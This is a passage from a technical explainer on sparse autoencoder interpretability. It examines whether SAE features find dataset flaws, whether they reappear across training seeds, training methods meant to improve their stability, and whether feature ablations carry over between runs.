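Claims that SAEs help researchers find flaws in datasets also need comparison with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset where the task was to tell text by ChatGPT from text by people. One of the best SAE features, with an AUROC of 0.82, was active mainly on full stops. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style. But when they ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over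 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation, which means they could have found the flaw without an SAE.

The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be doubtful. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three large language models differed from the label 25% of the time. Logistic regression could also detect such errors, but the single feature was right considerably more often on the sentences whose labels were apparently wrong. This may be because the logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels, while a single feature can adapt to them only a little.

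In both cases, researchers found the first clue with an SAE and confirmed it with a simpler method once they knew what to look for. That order is expected if Peng and colleagues are right, though two cases are weak evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves see some advantages for SAEs here. Public dictionaries come with labels, and they divide a pattern into several features, whereas a classifier gives only one overall direction. The dataset comparisons showed that language models that read the texts directly are also strong competitors.

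In the synthetic results, three of the four designs recovered little besides the most common features. This is a more serious limit, because a researcher looking for something unexpected will often be looking for something rare. A concept that affects one document in 100,000 may never get a feature, and searching the dictionary would not reveal that it was missing.

Korznikov and colleagues did not test discovery, so it is unknown how much discovery depends on learned directions. One could test this by running a fully trained SAE and the three frozen baselines on the same pair of datasets, then counting how many of each one's hypotheses a separate judge confirms by reading the texts. If the frozen baselines produced as many confirmed hypotheses, SAEs could still be useful for exploring text, but their success would be weak evidence about the concepts inside the language model.

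## Does a second training run find the same features?

Another way to check a dictionary is to train it again with a different seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. If the features belong to the language model, the second run should find them too. If it finds others, some features in a public dictionary exist only because of the weights its training started from.

### How to compare two dictionaries

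Feature numbers do not correspond between dictionaries, so researchers look for pairs of features that point in similar directions, using cosine similarity:

cos(**d**, **d**′) = **d** · **d**′ / (‖**d**‖ ‖**d**′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Studies of language models often count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come this close, so chance cannot explain such a match. But 0.7 is a loose standard, because each direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length (0.7² = 0.49).

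The simplest method pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but it can pair several features with the same neighbour. One-to-one matching prevents this. In the made-up example below, the first run has features A1 and A2, and the second has B1 and B2.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. One-to-one matching instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because the similarities of these pairs add up to 1.65, compared with 1.10 for the other pairing. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total without checking every possible pairing.

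### How many features do two runs share?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their seeds. They matched the features twice, once by encoder row and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature in the other SAE and both similarities were at least 0.7.

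Paulo and Belrose first reported in January 2025 that two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour instead of one-to-one hardly changed the share on Pythia, because most features' one-to-one matches were also their nearest neighbours.

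As more SAEs are trained, the share of features unique to one run falls, but slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, so some features might never reappear in any practical number of runs.

Features that appeared in more runs had better label scores on average, but many that appeared only once also had good labels. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Someone who searches a single dictionary could therefore miss a concept that is in another run's dictionary.

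Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between runs, because absorption gets worse with longer training and fewer active features, and both changes made the runs more alike. They attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), so different starting weights can lead to different optima.

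The number of features two runs share also depends on the SAE's design. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features between runs than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones in 2025. Different numbers of dead features may explain part of the disagreement, because the measured consistency depends on which features a study counts.

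Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Two of its dictionaries may therefore resemble each other partly because they started out alike. For example, finding similar features at two neighbouring layers is weaker evidence that the model carries a feature from one layer to the next than it would be if the SAEs had started from different seeds.

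### Which features reappear?

An overlap of 42% could mean that the same features return every time, or that each run finds a different random selection. To find out, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and K set to 64. Again, only the starting weights differed. They took one SAE's features and estimated the probability that each would reappear in another run:

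reappearance probability = other runs with a feature at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 / 95

They call a feature stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. A stable feature therefore has a counterpart in at least 91 of the other 95 runs, and an unstable one in at most four. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average probability was about 0.75.

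This average is not comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, though it looks much better. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is a more lenient test, and used a smaller dictionary on a different model.

Stable and unstable features also differ in how often they activate and what their labels describe. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. The labels of unstable features often described spelling, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of unstable features' labels and 11.3% of stable features' labels, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of unstable labels and 32.0% of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only their labels.

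Unstable features contribute less than stable ones to the reconstruction and to the language model's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random features of each kind from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both. Which unstable features a run learns may not matter much to someone who only needs a good reconstruction, but it matters more to someone looking for a rare concept, because less frequent features are more likely to be missing from any given run.

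The table compares several SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2.

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
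| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are by far the most stable but reconstruct activations worst. JumpReLU, which both Gemma Scope suites use, is a good compromise. At 90.2% of variance explained, it has about a third as many unstable features as TopK.

A stable design is not necessarily accurate. TopK and BatchTopK are almost equally stable in the table, but TopK recovered far more of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Every run also minimises the same loss, so a fault that lowers it, such as absorption, could well appear in all of them.

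### Different features in the same space

When a feature fails to reappear, the second SAE may have missed that part of the activations, or it may have represented it with other directions. The earlier worked example illustrates the second possibility. Suppose one run learns the directions **d**₁ = (1, 0) and **d**₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and another learns **d**₁ and **d**₂ = (0, 1). Both can rebuild the activation vector (3.5, 3.2) exactly, the first with feature activations of 1.1 and 4 and the second with 3.5 and 3.2.

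The two dictionaries span the same plane but divide it differently. Nothing about this vector makes either **d**₂ or **d**₃ the right direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so they would count as the same feature under the usual threshold. A space with hundreds of dimensions allows many more sets of directions, most of which would not match this closely.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Measured by effective rank, the decoder directions of unstable features filled about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. Part of this gap may exist because there are far fewer unstable features, and a smaller set of vectors tends to fill a space less evenly.

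They then used the main directions among one run's unstable features to approximate the unstable features of other runs. The approximation was almost as good as it was for the first run's own features. This comparison matters because a subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a random vector's squared length by chance. A classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features by their directions also worked about as well on other runs as on that run.

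Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that shared subspaces can cause this kind of instability. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in random directions and the other 20 all lying in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 random features almost every time. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although the SAEs did recover roughly the right plane.

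This makes the explanation plausible for real models, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't proof. Some features may be unstable for other reasons. The result also helps users only a little, because they label, search and edit single features rather than subspaces.

### Stability in a random transformer

Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights can produce features with good labels. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether such features also reappear in a second training run. They trained SAEs in the same way on a trained GPT-2 and on one with random weights. Across a wide range of similarity thresholds, a large share of the trained model's features were stable, but few of the random model's were, even though many of its unstable features had labels with high detection scores.

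Reappearance therefore distinguishes a trained model from a random one in a case where label scores may not. This is good evidence that stable features reflect something the model learned, at least for TopK SAEs on GPT-2. But the evidence is about whole dictionaries, so it does not guarantee that the model uses any particular stable feature.

### Building a dictionary from several runs

If stable features carry most of the useful information, one could collect them from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of independently trained SAEs and removed near-duplicates, again using the 0.7 threshold. They estimated how likely each remaining feature was to reappear, then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most likely ones and trained it briefly.

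The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and was competitive with it on SAEBench. An SAE started from the least likely features was much worse, and one started from a random selection fell in between. A modest number of source SAEs provided enough stable features to fill most of the dictionary.

The pooled dictionary is stable partly because its features were selected for stability, so the more interesting result is that reconstruction hardly got worse. During the brief training, some features became less likely to reappear in other runs, which suggests that less stable directions can still help reconstruct activations. The method takes a lot of compute because it requires training several SAEs to get one, and the results don't show that a single training run could achieve the same thing.

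### Does more training data help?

In the main GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features fell as Gerasimov and colleagues trained on more tokens, but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. The share of stable features kept growing, though more and more slowly.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on much smaller amounts of data (5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors) and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million, and very close with 25 million. The features needed much more data to become similar. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, whatever the similarity.

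| Design | Training vectors | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately long before its features stabilize, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that another run would find the same features.

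The SAEs behind these figures probably started from the same weights rather than from different seeds. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs from a ReLU SAE, and in two of them the matched features have the same number, such as 2782 in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, this would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. If so, the common start may partly explain the high "same partner" figures, and the overlap between different seeds could be lower.

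Even paired features with the same number can differ in meaning. Feature 2782 in the smaller run had a label about the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, while its partner's label described mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Another pair, with a similarity above 0.8, had nearly identical labels about comparative words followed by "than".

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, more data would eventually make two dictionaries identical except for the order of their features. The most important conditions are that training finds the best possible solution and that only one such solution exists. The differences between seeds suggest that at least one condition fails in practice, which more data alone cannot fix.

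### Training methods meant to improve stability

One proposed remedy, from *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), limits how far a feature's encoder row **e** can depart from its decoder direction **d** by requiring their dot product to equal 1. The two can still point in different directions.

Suppose only one feature is present, with encoder row **e** and direction **d**. If the activation vector is 4**d**, the feature's activation should be 4. Ignoring biases, the encoder computes 4(**e** · **d**), which equals 4 only if **e** · **d** = 1. The row (1, −0.75) and direction (1, 0) in the earlier worked example satisfy this condition. In several public SAEs, the dot product was close to 1 for many features but near zero for a substantial share. Features with a low dot product tended to have worse labels and were less likely to have a close counterpart in another dictionary.

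To enforce the condition, the method trains a free vector **a** for each feature and calculates the encoder row from it:

**e** = **a** + [(1 − **a** · **d**) / ‖**d**‖²] **d**

For example, if **a** is (0.4, −0.75) and **d** is (1, 0), their dot product is 0.4. The formula adds 0.6**d** and gives (1, −0.75).

On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 65,000 features, two aligned SAEs were more similar to each other throughout training than two ordinary ones. The aligned SAEs also reconstructed activations better and had almost no dead features. Brzozowski and Chung measured stability as the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, which does not show how many more features would count as shared. Some of the gain in similarity may also come from having fewer dead features, since these are unlikely to resemble anything in another run. The stability test used 50 million tokens, while most public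 suites were trained on billions, so it is unclear whether the advantage would last through longer training.

Another remedy is to tie the features to the data. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real or representative activation vectors or, in a relaxed version, close to one. They reported much more stable dictionaries for vision models.

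In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung argue that this stability came from the starting point. The archetypal SAEs began with decoder directions taken from k-means, which divides data into clusters and finds the centre of each. Every run used the same centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. The ordinary SAEs used for comparison had a different random start in each run.

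They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means start to separate the two effects. The table gives the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between matched features in two runs, and the share of variance explained. The vision experiment used images of rabbits, and the language experiment used one layer of Pythia-160M.

| SAE | Distance, vision | Variance explained, vision | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
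|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, common start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, common start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with a common start was the most stable in both experiments, so the archetypal constraint reduced stability. In a separate test on Pythia, where both kinds of SAE started from different random directions, the distance between runs after 50 million tokens was about 0.17 for TopK SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal SAEs.

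Training runs can share an initialization if the aim is to get comparable dictionaries, but agreement between those dictionaries is then no evidence that the data or the model determines the features. Brzozowski and Chung therefore recommend using different initializations and checking whether the dictionaries become more similar during training.

They also point out that cosine similarity can mislead when all activation vectors share a large average, because any directions taken from them will look alike. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves them pointing in opposite directions. On Pythia, subtracting the average lowered the mean similarity between cluster centres from 0.36 to almost zero. The results in the table include this correction.

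Their critique covers only the stability claim, and they tested one layer of a small language model and one class of images with default settings. The archetypal constraint could still help in other ways, such as making features easier to relate to real examples.

### Do edits carry over?

The comparisons so far have mostly concerned feature directions. Two features with similar directions can still be active on different tokens or with different strengths, so ablating them can have different effects. In the worked example, both runs learned **d**₁ exactly, but ablating that feature on the vector (3.5, 3.2) removes (1.1, 0) in one run and (3.5, 0) in the other.

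In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether ablating a feature has the same effect as ablating its match in an SAE trained from a different seed. Li trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on activations from DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Each of the three settings had five SAEs trained from different seeds. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched them one to one with features in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

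If **δ** is the change in the model's output after ablating a feature, and **δ**′ is the change after ablating its match, the output error is:

output error = Σ‖**δ**′ − **δ**‖² / Σ‖**δ**‖²

The sums are over all the output vectors for a set of images. Li counted an ablation as carried over if the error was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the original change. For example, if ablating the match moves the output in the same direction but only half as far, the error is exactly 0.25, which still counts.

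| Setting | Features per SAE | Active features per token | Ablations that carried over | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

The choice of 0.25 as the tolerance does not change the order of the settings. With a tolerance of 0.1, the shares for DINOv2 were 7.5% at layer 6 and 61.1% at layer 11. With 0.5, they were 16.3% and 74.9%.

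Two controls had a pass rate of 0%. In one, the second SAE's decoder directions stayed random during training. In the other, Li shuffled the matches between the trained SAEs, so that each feature was paired with another feature's partner. Another control used SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of its 5,120 pairs passed. Chance therefore cannot explain the results, but these controls are easy to beat, and beating them does not make a 12% success rate useful to someone who wants to repeat an edit.

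Running the rest of the model for every ablation is expensive, so Li also looked for a cheaper test. It compares what the two features contribute at the layer where the SAE sits:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two features' decoder directions. ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations across all tokens, so it is high if the features are active on the same tokens. r is the match's overall activation strength divided by the original feature's. The error is zero only if all three are 1.

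Suppose two features have very similar directions (c = 0.95) and are equally strong overall (r = 1), but are active on somewhat different tokens (ρ = 0.8). The layer error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.48. This is above 0.25, so the test predicts that the ablation will not carry over, despite the similar directions.

The formula also shows that the usual threshold of 0.7 is loose for editing. Even if two features are active on exactly the same tokens and their relative strength is ideal, the layer error is at least 1 − c², which is 0.51 when c is 0.7. Reducing the error to 0.25 requires a similarity of at least 0.87 between the directions. Many features that count as shared between runs would therefore probably fail as substitutes for each other in an edit.

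The layer error predicted the outcome wrongly for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based only on the similarities of the encoder rows and decoder directions. However, the layer error can miss differences that arise later in the model. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the pair failed again on new images. Li added the layer-error test after seeing the main results, though the test also did better than the direction-based rule on a new sample of features.

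Li also tried replacing a feature with several features from the other SAE, in case the second run had split it. This helped only a little: at layer 11 of DINOv2, a weighted combination of all the features passed for 1,852 pairs, compared with 1,790 for single matches. The result does not rule out shared subspaces, because the method gives each feature one fixed weight for all tokens. In the worked example, the weight on **d**₁ needed to reproduce the contribution of **d**₃ from those of **d**₁ and **d**₂ varies between activation vectors.

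These results come from image models and small SAEs trained on 4,000 images, so the pass rates may be quite different for language models. Li tested ablation, the simplest edit, but did not test adding a feature's direction, where differences in the feature's natural activity should matter less.

### Citing a feature by its number

Two SAEs trained with different seeds can number their features differently even if they have the same model, layer, site, width and L0, and a feature in one may have no close counterpart in the other. Anyone who cites a feature by number therefore needs to identify the exact SAE file. Publishing the feature's encoder row and decoder direction as well would let other researchers look for its nearest match in their own dictionaries.

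A claim about a pattern in a dataset, such as the repeated phrase that Jiang and colleagues found, does not need a second training run. But if someone claims that a language model has its own unit for a concept, it matters a great deal whether the feature reappears in a second run. A convincing counterpart should have a similar direction, activate on the same text and have nearly the same effect when ablated.

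Users of Gemma Scope cannot repeat its training exactly, but they can train a small comparison SAE on public text with little compute. Brzozowski and Chung's runs on 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes each on one graphics processor. Finding a close match to a Gemma Scope feature in the small SAE would be useful evidence that the feature does not depend on one training run. Failing to find a match would be much weaker evidence that it does, because features are still changing after so few tokens and the training text would be different.
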